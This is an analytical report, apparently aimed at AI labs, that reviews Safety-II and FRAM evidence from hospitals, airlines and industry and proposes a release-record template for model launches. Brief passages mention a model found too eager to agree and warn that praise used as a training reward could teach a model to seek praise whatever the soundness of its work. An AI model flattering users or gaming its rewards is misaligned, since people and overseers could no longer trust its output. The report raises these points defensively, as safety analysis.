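| What changed, and who will get it | Three training changes in one update, for all paying users |
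| Version tested and version released | Tested version 12, released version 13, repeated 6 of 20 tests |
| Tests planned, completed and shortened | 20 planned, 18 completed in full, 2 shortened because version 12 came three days late |
| Elicitation | Two days and five attempts per task (usually four days and ten attempts) |
| Limits set in advance, and results | All scores below the thresholds, one within two points |
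| Objections and answers | A tester found the model too eager to agree. Two colleagues read 50 conversations and disagreed. The tester was not persuaded |
| Errors caught, and where | The second reader found a wrong score in the draft report |
| Adjustments that kept the work going | An engineer lent the evaluators 40 machines overnight |
| Decision, alternatives and names | Release to 5% of users for a week, then to all; the group rejected an immediate full release |
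| Safeguards checked on this version | Both filters tested, one alert threshold changed |
| Who can reverse the release, and when they last practised | The engineer on duty, practised in March |
| Outcome after 30 and 90 days | Left blank at release |

Before launch, the lab should lock every entry except the outcome, so that nobody can rewrite a doubt once the result is known. Someone who took no part in the decision should fill in the outcome. Lawyers may worry that written objections will surface in a lawsuit, so the lab should agree with them beforehand on who may read the records and how long to keep them.

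Evaluators and engineers already have most of this information, so the main work is collecting it. A reasonable first guess is an hour for a coordinator, 15 minutes for each of four team leads, half an hour for a second reader, and half an hour for each of the two follow-ups. That makes three and a half hours per release, or 175 hours a year for 50 releases.

The record only shows where to look, so the lab should also choose five releases at random each year and study them in depth, using interviews and logs. At 40 hours each, these studies would add 200 hours and bring the yearly total to 375, or about a fifth of one full-time job. The lab should measure how long its first ten records take and correct the estimate.

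Minor updates should have entries too. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it proactively, then concluded that no launch is small. A lab with hundreds of minor updates could write a four-line entry for most of them and complete the full page for a randomly chosen tenth. It should also check how often an entry repeats the previous release's wording exactly, since people who find a form too long tend to copy the last one.

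## What the evidence from healthcare shows

Keeping release records and studying five releases a year in depth would take a lab about 375 hours, so it matters whether the effort improves safety. Hospitals have been trying out Safety-II for years. Their studies measure how well people understand the work, what staff think of the method, whether the work changes, or whether patients do better. Only patient outcomes are direct evidence about safety, and few studies have measured them.

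### Sixteen tools and few patient outcomes

Birkeli and colleagues screened 5,298 records, read 126 articles in full and kept 22, from which they identified 16 tools for learning from work that goes well. Five of the 22 described a tool without testing it. The other 17 came from seven high-income countries, and most relied on staff surveys or interviews.

The reviewers left out FRAM because others had already reviewed it. *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method as a health care research methodology* (McGill, Smith and colleagues, 2022) reviews 31 healthcare papers on the method. The most common aim, in 20 of them, was to understand a process.

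Better understanding can be useful in itself. In one study that Birkeli and colleagues included, Anderson and Watt re-examined a London health trust's investigations of "never events", mistakes so serious that hospitals should always prevent them. They found 144 mismatches between the work and the conditions for doing it, and the investigators had proposed no action for almost half. The trust could act on this list, but the study does not show that this would have prevented another mistake.

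Staff opinion is mostly favourable. The most studied tool is Learning from Excellence, in which staff report a colleague's good work much as they would an incident. At the children's intensive care unit in Birmingham that introduced it, 93% of survey respondents agreed that it can improve morale and 87% that it can improve care. In a French unit, 88% said that stress in emergencies had decreased, but none of the changes in that survey was statistically significant.

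Birkeli and colleagues rated two studies with objective measures, one of antibiotic use and one of cardiac arrests, as high quality. But they used a tool that rates each study against the standards for its own design, and both studies compared a single unit with its own past.

### Praise and antibiotics

In *Impact of Positive Feedback on Antimicrobial Stewardship* (2019), Jones, Isaac and colleagues used Learning from Excellence to try to reduce antibiotic use in the same 31-bed Birmingham unit. From July to December 2017, the project team sent a report of praise to staff who wrote a "gold-standard" prescription or gave a new antibiotic promptly. They sent 554 reports and held 76 short interviews to gather ideas for improvement. The study had no control group. They compared the results with those from the same months of 2016, because the mix of patients changes with the seasons.

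Antibiotic use fell by 6.5%, from 2.15 to 2.01 doses per bed per day. Use of meropenem, which acts against a wide range of bacteria, fell by 17.6%, from about 0.37 to 0.30 doses. The rate of infections caught in hospital did not change significantly, which is some reassurance that the reduction did no harm.

The changes in process were uneven. Gold-standard prescriptions rose from 46% to 73%. Staff were also supposed to note when they had decided to treat an infection, but they did so only 47% of the time, with no improvement. Jones and colleagues suggest that the difference came from how much feedback each person received, since about 30 people wrote prescriptions, many times a day, while about 300 shared the task of noting decisions. This explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results.

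Documentation of daily antibiotic reviews rose from 36% to 66%, although nobody received praise for it. Jones and colleagues mention the Hawthorne effect, in which people work differently because they know someone is studying them. A project that criticised bad prescriptions might have had the same effect.

The hospital was also restricting another antibiotic, piperacillin-tazobactam, at the time. Doctors could have used more meropenem in its place, so the fall in meropenem use is more impressive. But the restriction also makes the total harder to interpret, because the study counted doses and some drugs need more doses a day than others.

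Conventional methods can also produce large reductions. In a Saudi children's intensive care unit, a specialist advised on antibiotics three times a week, enforced restrictions and helped to train staff. *Antimicrobial stewardship program in a pediatric intensive care unit* reports that days of meropenem treatment fell by 31.4%. The measures differ too much to rank the two projects.

It is also debatable how much of the Birmingham result can be credited to Safety-II. Jones and colleagues drew on the idea and asked in interviews how good work came about. But most of the feedback rewarded people for following a written standard, which is closer to enforcing work-as-imagined than to studying work-as-done.

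### The save of the month

*Collaborative approach to reducing cardiac arrests in an acute medical unit* (McGregor, Chohan and O'Reilly, 2017) describes a project at Wishaw General Hospital in Scotland. For its "save of the month", a team chose a case that had gone well, worked out what had helped, and looked for ways to make those things happen more reliably. The unit's cardiac arrest rate fell 74%, from 4.3 to 1.1 per 1,000. Birkeli and colleagues' table misprints the first rate as 4.3 per 100, which would make the fall 97%.

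A fall of 74% is large, but the unit began with one of the highest rates in its organisation. An unusually high rate is often partly due to bad luck, so it tends to fall afterwards. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose ten identical units each average nine arrests a year. By chance alone, the worst of them will have about 14 in a typical year. Its expected number for the next year is still nine, which would be a fall of about 36% without anyone changing anything.

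This problem is common because hospitals often start such projects where the numbers are worst. *Reducing cardiac arrests in the acute admissions unit*, by Beckett, Inglis and colleagues, describes a unit in Stirling that had more arrests than any other ward in its hospital when the project began.

Arrests were also falling elsewhere. ihub's *Reducing cardiac arrests for people at risk of deterioration in hospital care* reports a 27% fall across 16 Scottish hospitals between 2013 and 2019. If Wishaw's rate had dropped by 36% through regression and by another 27% with the national trend, it would have reached about 2.0 per 1,000, still well above 1.1. These figures are rough, but they suggest something at Wishaw probably helped.

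The save of the month may not have caused the reduction in cardiac arrests. McGregor and colleagues also charted which processes were unreliable and introduced standard procedures for observing patients. According to NHS Education for Scotland's *Reducing cardiac arrests in an acute medical unit (AMU)*, the unit was also a pilot site for a wider safety programme. Finding unreliable steps and standardising them is Safety-I, and the study design does not separate its effect from that of studying good cases.

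Research on medical emergency teams, which hospitals send to patients who are getting worse, gives further reason for caution. *Long term effect of a medical emergency team on cardiac arrests* reports that arrests at one hospital fell by 40% while staff were still preparing for the team's introduction. *Six year audit of cardiac arrests and medical emergency team calls* (Buist, Harrison and colleagues, 2007) notes that several single-hospital studies had found fewer arrests than in the past, but the only randomised study had not confirmed the benefit.

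### Huddles that changed little

A safety huddle is a short staff meeting about risks and recent problems. Wahl, Stenmarker and Ros (2022, *Experience of learning from everyday work in daily safety huddles*) followed a Swedish intensive care unit for newborns that introduced a Safety-II version of the huddle with Hollnagel's help. Staff met for five to ten minutes in the afternoon to discuss questions such as how they had succeeded that day.

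The researchers surveyed staff about safety culture in October 2018, when the huddles began, and three more times up to December 2020. They received 151 responses across the four surveys, with response rates between 44% and 59%. The study had no comparison unit.

Almost nothing changed. The median answer to "In my workplace, we learn from what works well" was 4 out of 5 in every survey. The only significant change between surveys was for the worse, as staff agreed less in December 2020 than in October 2019 that they spoke up when something was about to go wrong. But the survey had 11 items. If none had really changed and the items were independent, the chance that at least one would cross the usual threshold for significance is:

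1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 43%

The result is also only weak evidence against huddles. Most scores were already high, which left little room for improvement. The unit cut the meetings from daily to twice a week, and some never took place. For a time it had one manager instead of two, and the last survey came during the pandemic.

A more basic problem in the interviews was that staff found it hard to describe things that had gone well. In another study from Birkeli and colleagues' review, Watt and colleagues asked staff at three British hospitals about the biggest or most recent difficulty they had faced when giving a blood transfusion, and what they did about it. Staff described in detail how they worked around shortages and faulty equipment. People may find it easier to recall a problem they got around than a day when nothing went wrong.

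### Using FRAM to change care

Several teams have used FRAM to redesign processes as well as map them. In *Participatory design of an improvement intervention*, McNab, Freestone and colleagues (2018) studied how family doctors, nurses and receptionists in one Scottish region deal with possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their model had 14 foreground functions. One, recording observations such as pulse and breathing rate, fed into four others, including the hospital's assessment of the patient.

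One doctor said he had known at once that a patient needed to go to hospital, so he took only the temperature and pulse. That saved him time, but hospital staff wanted the missing measurements. An audit of out-of-hours admissions seemed to show the same habit, with complete observations for 64% of patients with a possible infection and 34% of those with suspected sepsis. Daytime admissions showed no such drop. The 64% figure cannot be quite right, because it means 32 of 50 patients had complete observations, but only 31 had a breathing rate on record.

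The team's solution was for hospital staff to ask for every measurement when the doctor phones to arrange an admission. The hospital then gets its information without the doctor having to fill in a form at the bedside. McNab and colleagues had no comparison group and had not yet evaluated their full set of changes. They acknowledge that simply discussing the suggestions in a mixed team might have worked as well. They credit FRAM with bringing interviews and audit data together in a single picture of the system, but they did not compare it with discussion alone.

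Luijcks, Visser and colleagues (2025), in *Using FRAM visualisations in quality improvement projects*, studied how two Dutch university hospitals manage blood thinners around an operation. Staff found the FRAM diagrams confusing, so the researchers replaced the hexagons with a simpler chart that ran from left to right. Staff used this chart to come up with several ideas. In a test that lasted only six weeks, both hospitals held a meeting about each patient a week before surgery, and pharmacy assistants phoned patients a week ahead instead of the day before to check what they were taking.

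At one hospital, the surgeon, anaesthetist and pharmacist liked the meeting. At the other, where a planner attended instead of a pharmacist, the surgeon concluded that the planner was already monitoring things closely and that the meeting added little. The study had no control group and mainly measured how staff experienced the method. Luijcks and colleagues also left out FRAM's later steps, in which analysts assess variability and its effects, and they question whether a project like theirs needs those steps. Their study therefore supports mapping and discussing the work, but it did not test functional resonance.

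The clearest change in process came from a study that did not use FRAM. *Effect of improvement measures in reducing interruptions in a Japanese hospital pharmacy* (Kojima, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2023) combined resilience engineering with a causal loop diagram, which shows how changes in one part of a system feed back on another. Phone calls and visits to the counter interrupted the pharmacists every 2.6 minutes, and asking nurses to call less had never helped.

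The pharmacy was short of staff, so it delivered medicines to the wards only four times a day. Nurses who needed something sooner had to phone and collect it. They also phoned because they could not see whether a medicine was on its way. The hospital introduced pick-up boxes, extra deliveries on request and a screen that showed the status of each prescription. Median calls about oral and topical medicines fell from 43 to 18 a day, and visits to the counter fell from 55 to 15.

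Kojima and colleagues compared five days in February 2017 with five in July 2020, without a control group. Much else could have changed in three years, including the number of prescriptions during the pandemic, and the hospital had also hired a clerk. However, the calls that the remedy targeted fell most. Questions about a medicine's status went from ten a day to one, while miscellaneous calls barely changed. A general drop in workload would probably have reduced both. The study found fewer interruptions, but it did not measure dispensing errors, so it can't show whether patients were safer.

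### The Dutch trial

One trial, planned by Van Dijk, Meulman and colleagues (2021) in *Can using the functional resonance analysis method*, could have separated FRAM's effect from a background trend. In its stepped-wedge design, every ward eventually receives the intervention, but at a randomly assigned time, so researchers can compare wards that have had it with wards that are still waiting.

The plan covered three topics: screening frail older patients for risks, giving high-risk medicines, and checking patients' medication at discharge. The researchers wanted ten wards for each topic, or 30 in all. Two wards per topic would start in each of five two-month periods. An outside statistician would draw the order, although wards could rule out months when they expected an audit or a staff shortage.

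For each ward, the researchers would build one FRAM model from the protocols and another from about eight interviews, then discuss the differences with staff at a feedback meeting. The ward would draw up an action plan. Data collection would last 16 months and include interviews about changes roughly four weeks after the meeting and about two months after the intervention.

The main outcomes were compliance with safety indicators and nurses' scores on a resilience questionnaire. The indicator for frail patients was the share screened within 24 hours of admission, and the indicator for discharge was the share of patients whose medication had been checked. For high-risk medicines, staff would report how often two people had checked a dose correctly, because the computer system required them to register a check whether or not they had done it properly.

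Even if the trial had been completed, it would have left important questions open. The researchers did not calculate how many wards they needed, so a finding of no effect might only have meant that the trial was too small. The indicators also measured compliance rather than harm. If a ward had used FRAM to identify a pointless part of its protocol and then dropped that part, its score could have fallen while its care improved.

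In their July 2026 paper on the discharge study, van Dijk and colleagues report that the pandemic prevented them from using the randomised design. Wards instead joined when they had time, and the researchers did not determine the effect on the safety indicators. They also gave up measuring nurses' resilience before and after. The discharge part of the trial therefore has no outcome results, and the 2026 paper gives none for the other two topics.

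The remaining evidence is a study of nine wards without a comparison group. The wards listed 12 changes, three of which they had already made. Several were conventional, such as reminding doctors to start the discharge procedure earlier or setting one weekend procedure for the whole hospital. The researchers could not follow up to see whether the changes lasted or helped.

The researchers learned more about the obstacles. Eight wards could not arrange a feedback meeting on schedule, so the researchers sent posters first, and two wards received a recorded presentation instead. Contact people on the wards had other priorities and felt cut off from a study conducted mostly online. Staff unfamiliar with FRAM needed a long explanation. Wards with a standing task force on medication reflected more and made more concrete suggestions, though they may already have been better at improving their work.

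### The case for incident reports

Some patient-safety researchers doubt that hospitals should shift attention away from failures. In *The Rise of Patient Safety-II* (Carson-Stevens, Donaldson and Sheikh, 2018), three of them concede that few evaluations show a convincing fall in harm, even though hospitals have invested heavily in learning from incidents. They blame the weak link between learning and action, because hospitals collect too many reports, analyse too few and seldom test a remedy.

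They raise four challenges to Safety-II. Other industries have learned a great deal from failures that resemble those in healthcare. Research on the causes of harm has begun to produce effective remedies. Incident reports also record what injured patients went through, and leaving them unread is disrespectful. Finally, hospitals that cannot keep up with their incident reports are unlikely to be able to analyse the far greater number of cases that go right.

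The second challenge has the best evidence. PINCER, a programme in which pharmacists use computer searches to find and correct risky prescriptions, grew out of descriptive research on medication errors and was effective in a randomised trial. None of the Safety-II studies above provides comparable evidence. But the trial tested only one remedy, so it cannot show that studying errors is generally a better way to find remedies than studying normal work.

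The last challenge applies mainly to organisations that try to analyse every success, and analysing a random sample would avoid most of the problem. Carson-Stevens and colleagues want hospitals to learn from unsafe, mediocre and excellent care together. They object to abandoning incident reports, but the modest claim for Safety-II does not require hospitals to do that.

Some of the evidence for Safety-I comes from a before-and-after comparison with the same weaknesses as the one at Wishaw. In the background to their 2021 study protocol, van Dijk and colleagues describe a Dutch safety programme, built largely on guidelines and protocols, that ran from 2008 to 2012. Preventable harm fell from 2.3% to 1.6% over that period, but a later comparison of 2012 with 2016 found no further fall.

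### What a lab could borrow

The healthcare findings most likely to transfer to AI labs are those that depend on how people divide work rather than on anything medical. A lab cannot use the percentages to predict its own results. For example, it cannot estimate how many faulty evaluations it would catch from a 6.5% fall in antibiotic use. Most of these studies also could not establish what caused their results.

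The pharmacy study is the best example. Evaluators who cannot see whether a checkpoint is ready will message the training team, just as nurses phoned the pharmacists. A page showing each checkpoint's status should reduce those messages for the same reason. The lab could count the messages in its chat records for months before and after the change, which would be a much better test than the study's two sets of five days.

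A lab could also have the problem described in the sepsis study. A red-teamer who has seen enough to call a model dangerous has little reason to run the remaining tests, but the engineers building the safeguards need to know which attacks worked. The engineers could ask for those results at the handover, as the Scottish hospital staff did on the phone, and let the red-teamer decide the order of the work.

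People in an AI lab may have less trouble with FRAM diagrams, since many of them read technical diagrams every day, but competing priorities would be just as much of an obstacle. A lab should therefore give the study to a group that already meets regularly and includes every team involved, and show colleagues a simple chart instead of the full model. Interviewers will probably learn more by asking colleagues what difficulty they last had to work around than by asking what went well.

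Praise might help human code reviewers because they, like Birmingham's prescribers, are a small group making the same kind of decision many times a day. A lab should not assume the same approach is safe for AI agents. If praise becomes a reward in training, a model can learn to produce whatever earns praise, whether or not the work is sound.

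## What the evidence from aviation and other industries shows

Few of the hospital studies could check their findings against an independent record. Airlines often can, because flight recorders run whether or not anyone is observing the crew. Airlines were studying ordinary flights years before Hollnagel published FRAM in 2004.

### Watching normal flights

In 1994 Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether its pilots used the teamwork skills it had taught them. Regular check flights exposed gaps in skill but did not show how crews normally worked together. Delta and the University of Texas put observers in the spare cockpit seat on more than 450 scheduled flights. The method grew into the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), and Continental Airlines ran the first full audit in 1996.

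Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003), in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*, set out the rules of the method they developed. Observers record threats, such as bad weather or a malfunction, the crew's errors, and how the crew handled both. Incident reports miss most of this because crews usually deal with a threat or an error before it leads to an incident.

Observers train for five days, including two days of practice on real flights. Most are ordinary pilots from the same airline, and both management and the pilots' union must nominate them. Each watches no more than 15 flights, partly because writing one up can take three or four hours. At that rate, an audit of 450 flights needs at least 30 observers and 1,350 to 1,800 hours of writing.

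Much of the procedure exists to win the pilots' trust. Observers leave out names, dates and flight numbers, and a crew can refuse to take part. Management and the union sign an agreement that nobody will use the data to discipline a pilot. After more than 2,200 flights, Klinect and colleagues knew of no pilot disciplined over an audit. They advise airlines to suspend an audit immediately if many crews refuse. A lab that asks to observe its engineers at work could treat refusals the same way.

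After the flights, an analyst and several airline staff review the entries and correct mistakes, such as an error logged because a pilot omitted a callout that no written procedure requires. Whether something counts as an error therefore depends on the written procedure, even if a crew's own way works better. When crews often depart from one procedure on purpose, the airline treats that as a problem to work on.

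A lab could do all of this without a FRAM model, by sending trained observers to watch evaluators at work and record the difficulties and how people handled them, then repeating the exercise a year later.

### Did the audits change anything?

After its 1996 audit, Continental made major changes, including an error management course for every pilot. It repeated the audit in 2000. Captain Don Gunther, who managed the airline's human factors training, reported a 70% fall in unstable approaches, which are landing approaches that break the criteria for stability. Slides from Continental Airlines (2006) instead give falls of 60% in unstable approaches and 70% in checklist errors. Gunther may have mistakenly used the checklist figure for unstable approaches.

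According to the slides, recorded flight data confirmed the fall in unstable approaches. This confirmation matters more than the disagreement over ten percentage points, because pilots may fly more carefully when observed, and recorders also cover unobserved flights.

Klinect and colleagues mention no comparison airline, so other changes between 1996 and 2000 may have contributed to the improvement. The course might also have worked just as well without the audit. Unstable approaches are warning signs, so a drop in them does not establish a drop in accidents. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, also cites the improvement at Continental, but it relies on Klinect and colleagues and so adds no separate confirmation. Airlines run the audits voluntarily, and the FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006) requires no approval or monitoring by the regulator.

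### Recording what pilots do well

American Airlines began a programme based explicitly on Safety-II in 2018, as it recounts in *Trailblazers into Safety-II*. Observers from its Learning and Improvement Team also sit in the cockpit, but they record useful behaviour instead of threats and errors. They sort it into 27 types under four headings: planning, coordinating, adapting and learning. The types include asking the other pilot for help and changing the level of automation.

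American Airlines' *Charting a New Approach* (2021) reports 2,052 such behaviours from 100 flights. About half were coordination and only 7% were learning, though learning is hard to observe from the cockpit. In 58% of cases, observers noted no outside pressure that had prompted the behaviour.

These numbers depend heavily on the observers' judgement. In an early check, four observers coded the same two flight reports:

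| What they coded | All four agreed | At least three agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of flight | 52% | 100% |
| Type of behaviour | 27% | 42% |
| Outside pressure | 30% | 57% |

The airline called this agreement surprisingly high for a team with new members, but in 58% of cases no more than two of the four chose the same type of behaviour. The team then reviewed the data again, removed 110 entries that showed only compliance with procedures, and added about 500 by splitting up long descriptions. It also wrote a codebook with examples. New observers who trained with it needed corrections to about 15% of their entries, which is encouraging, though the airline measured the earlier agreement differently.

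In the most discussed finding, observers recorded the fewest behaviours when the first officer flew and the captain monitored. Part of the difference came from a coding rule under which the captain always counts as the pilot flying while the aircraft is on the ground. The team recorded more than 44% of all behaviours on the ground, and the difference shrank when they excluded those behaviours.

In a separate survey of 102 pilots, 38% thought crews performed better when they themselves were monitoring, and 14% when they were flying. Captains especially preferred to monitor, although observers had recorded the least when captains did so. The survey and the counts may not conflict, because a crew that planned well may have little to adapt to. The airline would need to compare the counts with flight data before treating a high count as a sign of safety.

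The two most common pressures were air traffic control and weather, which were also the two most common threats in more than 3,000 observations from the airline's older LOSA programme. The new programme added examples of good responses, which instructors now use in training. Former LOSA observers needed about six months to stop looking mainly for errors, and the team later recruited people without that background. Two of the newer observers also tried FRAM. They found it slow and detailed but saw some promise in it for mapping work such as pushing an aircraft back from the gate.

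The airline evaluated the programme itself, with advice from NASA and a researcher at Ohio State University. In 2021 the team was still asking, "How has this data allowed AA to make changes that enhance safety?" It had budgeted 36 pilot-days a month for the work, plus part of an analyst's time.

Southwest Airlines also has a programme to learn what goes well and why. Aviation Week's *A New Approach To Resilient Performance In Aviation Safety* describes how NASA and Embry-Riddle researchers looked for good performance in video of simulator sessions. Simulators suit this work because researchers can put many crews through the same difficulty and compare those who cope with those who don't.

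### Good responses in bad events

In *Assessing Resilience and Human Variability Within Aviation Safety*, Coville, Guruswamy and colleagues (2024) advised the FAA on how to use Safety-II. Their employer, the research organisation MITRE, had reviewed the literature and found plenty of theory but few practical uses with an immediate benefit. They still recommended three methods: charting which safety barriers held in an event, asking 18 standard questions about how people coped, and using a language model to compare official guidance with what staff describe in voluntary reports.

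Researchers applied these methods to runway incursions. They used the questions to analyze a 2023 near-collision at Austin, charted the barriers in four incursions, and searched 1,700 reports. They concluded that human variability contributes to most incursions and is also a main reason why so few are fatal.

But that sample included only incursions, so it cannot show whether pilots do the same things on uneventful crossings. A lab would have the same problem if it asked a model to find good responses in its incident reports.

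### What reviews of FRAM have counted

The literature on FRAM is large, and more of it covers aviation than any other industry, followed by healthcare and industrial operations. Patriarca and colleagues narrowed 1,760 search results to 193 documents. Thirteen of the 355 authors contributed to more than 40% of those documents.

Hollnagel co-authored the review, and the six researchers who carried it out had worked with FRAM for more than eight years on average. Their experience helped them understand the studies, but it also gave them reasons to think well of the method. Their summary mentions "reportedly successful results" in industry. The form they filled in for each document had fields for the number of functions, the data sources, the software, and any comparison with other methods, but none for a measured effect on safety. Some of the 193 documents may report such an effect, but the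 researchers did not count them.

Newer reviews do not fill this gap. *Using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) in Aviation Safety* (Tian and Caponecchia, 2020) presents FRAM as a way to learn from work that goes well as well as from accidents. *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) on Aviation* (2023) covers 17 articles from 2017 to 2022, but its abstract repeats the 2020 review's phrase about successful results, so it is not an independent assessment.

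Practitioners have mixed views of FRAM. Farooqi, Ryan and Cobb (2021), in *Using expert perspectives to explore factors affecting choice of methods*, consulted 29 safety experts from industries including rail and nuclear power. In group exercises, some of the experts worked out how small variations might combine while maintenance crews were on a railway line. They could do this with or without experience of FRAM, and they valued the detailed recommendations it produced. But some did not understand the concepts, and some called the method time-consuming and complex. Working out how variations might combine may therefore be useful even to a team that never draws the full model.

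### Two methods in one press workshop

Analysts can test whether FRAM reveals more than an older method by applying both to the same work. Gholamnia, Matin and Atari (2018) did this in the press workshop of an Iranian car factory, in *Comparison of failure mode and effect analysis and functional resonance*. In failure mode and effects analysis, the older method, analysts list the ways each task or machine could fail, score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores. Poor lighting at the presses, for instance, scored 8 × 7 × 5 = 280.

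| | Failure mode analysis | FRAM |
|---|---|---|
| What the analysts counted | Ways to fail | Activities the work depends on |
| Total | 72 | 15 |
| Number that needed attention | 20 | 7 |
| An example | A forklift hits someone at a junction | Drawings arrive late because qualified staff are scarce |
| A proposed remedy | Convex mirrors | More staff |

The 20 failure modes found by failure mode analysis and the seven resonating functions found by FRAM are not comparable counts of hazards. A failure mode is a particular way that someone can get hurt or something can break, whereas a resonating function is an activity whose variations can spread to other activities. A late drawing, for example, might contribute to several failures or to none.

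Gholamnia and colleagues recommend using both methods, because one finds technical faults and the other organisational ones. They did not report checking either list against accident records, so the study can't show which method found more real hazards. The link to injury is also easier to see for the forklift than for the late drawings, which might make people hurry at the press or might only delay production.

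Other comparisons are similarly divided. In one shipping study that Patriarca and colleagues include, participants using FRAM named organisational hazards that they had missed with fault trees, which are diagrams of how failures combine. In a study of blood transfusion incidents, researchers compared several methods and none stood out. These results give a lab reason to try FRAM alongside its existing analyses, but a longer list of hazards would not prove that FRAM works.

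### Software operations

Engineers who keep large online services running do work much like an AI lab's. They often change complex systems, depend on automated alarms and review outages afterward. Patriarca and colleagues cover this field only briefly. They cite two publications that apply FRAM to software development, but they give no measured effect on outages or faults for either.

More usefully for outage reviews, they point out that analysts who use FRAM after an accident often start from the official report, which may contain little about normal work, so the model omits what the report missed. To fill these gaps, they draw on a debriefing guide from the online marketplace Etsy, in which reviewers ask people what they noticed, what they assumed everyone knew, and what made them call for help. A lab could ask the same questions after an outage and after an ordinary software update, then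 compare the answers.

The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) notes that flight data usually include the autopilot's mode but may leave out the button presses that selected it. Without them, an analyst cannot tell whether the pilot or the software changed the mode. An AI lab's logs would have the same defect if they recorded a changed setting but not whether an engineer or an agent changed it.

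### What decides whether the results transfer

Airlines make the same kind of approach thousands of times, so a lab should first check how often it repeats its own work. If 10% of approaches are unstable, an audit of 450 flights would find about 45. After a 60% reduction it would find about 18, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. A lab that makes 12 major releases a year and handles 10% of them badly would have a 28% chance of a year without a bad one (0.9¹²). The same 60% reduction would raise that chance only to 61% (0.96¹²), so one clean year would be weak evidence that the lab had improved.

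Feedback also has to arrive quickly. Airlines can tell from recorded flight data soon after landing whether an approach was stable, whereas an AI lab has to arrange to recheck its evaluation scores itself.

Comparisons over time require the task to stay similar. Continental could compare 2000 with 1996 because landing an airliner had changed little. Over four years, an AI lab would replace its models, most of its tests and many of its tools. The National Academies describe the same problem with new kinds of aircraft. Fuel data, for example, cannot be used to assess an electric engine, and the usual criteria for a stable approach may not suit an aircraft that tilts its rotors. A lab should therefore compare periods a few months apart and keep some tests unchanged between them.

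Airlines also have several independent sources of data. Mistakes in recorder data, observations or staff reports can be found by comparing each source with the others. NASA's national reporting system alone received more than 106,000 reports in 2023. Trust took time to build, and the US programme for pooling airlines' safety data has been in development for more than 15 years. A lab also has plenty of data, but its sources may share errors if one model writes the code, grades the tests and summarises the logs. At least one measure should come from people or software with no part in the original work, such as a second team that repeats a sample of evaluations without seeing the first scores.

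## Whether the method's claims can be proved wrong

A second team can show that an evaluation score is wrong by repeating the evaluation, but it is less clear what could show that Safety-II or FRAM is wrong. Critics charge that Safety-II is unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against it, because it traces good and bad outcomes to the same everyday adjustments. For example, an evaluator might rerun tasks that crashed. If the score holds up, the explanation is that her adjustment worked, and if a later check overturns the score, the explanation is that her adjustment combined badly with something else. Since Safety-II can explain either result, neither is evidence for it.

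A theory can be testable even if it attributes success and failure to the same cause. If a doctor claims that a drug helps most patients and harms a few, other people can test the claim once she says how many it harms, or which ones. To make Safety-II testable in the same way, its advocates would have to say which adjustments lead to trouble under which conditions before they know the outcome.

Analysts also have to define success in advance. In *Debates and politics in safety science*, Haavik (2021) reports, without taking a side, the criticism that Safety-II leaves success too vague and turns back into Safety-I once someone sets the boundaries. For a test, setting those boundaries matters more than whether the method is called Safety-I or Safety-II, because without them an analyst can count almost any result as a success.

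### What could count against each claim

People who argue about whether the method is testable often have different claims in mind:

| Claim | Example | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-II as an outlook | Organisations should study ordinary work as well as failures | No single result, though years of studies that taught nobody anything would |
| FRAM as a way of drawing models | Analysts should describe each activity by its six aspects | No single result, though analysts may find the diagrams unclear or draw them inconsistently |
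| A particular model's prediction | Reviewers miss more faults when the monitor's risk score arrives late | Reviewers miss no more faults when it is late |
| A claim of benefit | Teams that use FRAM catch more faulty evaluations | They catch no more than similar teams without it |

Researchers can directly test only the last two, but that does not make the outlook worthless. *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* gives the example of atomism. For most of the theory's history, nobody could have refuted it because atoms were too small to detect. This was a weakness, but dismissing atomism as pseudoscience would have been crude. The comparison gives Safety-II only limited support, because atomism eventually led to predictions that experimenters could check.

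### Cooper's critique

Cooper's *The Emperor has no clothes* (2020) groups Safety-II with two related movements, Safety Differently and Human and Organisational Performance. He calls them the "New View" and makes two main complaints about them.

One criticism of Safety-II and related approaches is that they have no methods of their own. Their advocates recommend briefings before a job, pauses during it and checks on whether people follow procedures, all of which safety managers already used. Task analysts were comparing planned work with actual work in the 1960s. Cooper makes an exception for FRAM in his conclusion, but not in the highlights of the version dated August 2022, where he writes that "there is nothing new". The exception matters to a lab that is considering FRAM.

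His other complaint is that no peer-reviewed study shows a benefit. He cites a 2018 review of 472 publications on resilience engineering that, by his account, reported none showing an effect on safety performance. He is writing about workplace safety, but in healthcare, uncontrolled studies of antibiotic use and cardiac arrests had reported improvements by then. Across both fields, it would be fairer to say that there is no controlled evidence of a benefit.

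Cooper is less convincing when he argues that the New View makes things worse. He compares deep-sea fishing where skippers alone decide whether to keep working in dangerous conditions with fishing under formal safety structures, which has half the rate of fatal incidents. He calls this the clearest view yet of the two philosophies in action. But he does not report that the skippers had adopted Safety-II, so the comparison mainly supports having formal safety structures. He also favours an alternative, behaviour-based safety, on which he has published for decades. He describes it as one of the most successful approaches in the history of the field, citing his own review.

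Cooper says the New View's propositions are untested, which doesn't mean they are untestable. He calls for field experiments on whether systems with more capacity to adapt are safer. If such experiments are possible, at least part of the theory can be proved wrong, and its advocates can be faulted only for not having tested it.

### A reply from sympathisers

In *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare*, Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues (2022) respond to much the same complaint without mentioning Cooper. They think well of Safety-II but concede most of the point about evidence. They write that few studies have developed and tested an intervention based on Safety-II, and that researchers who use FRAM often struggle to show that the process they studied improved.

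Verhagen and colleagues suggest that initial evidence could come from reinterpreting programmes that worked. One project in Michigan reduced bloodstream infections with a checklist and other measures. The project looks like Safety-I, but teams also had to fit the checklist to their own units, which Verhagen and colleagues regard as aligning work-as-imagined with work-as-done.

The charge of unfalsifiability is strongest here because an advocate could also have explained a failure of the project, by saying that the checklist constrained staff too much. Researchers could test the reinterpretation by predicting that units which adapted the checklist would have fewer infections than similar units which used it unchanged, and then comparing them.

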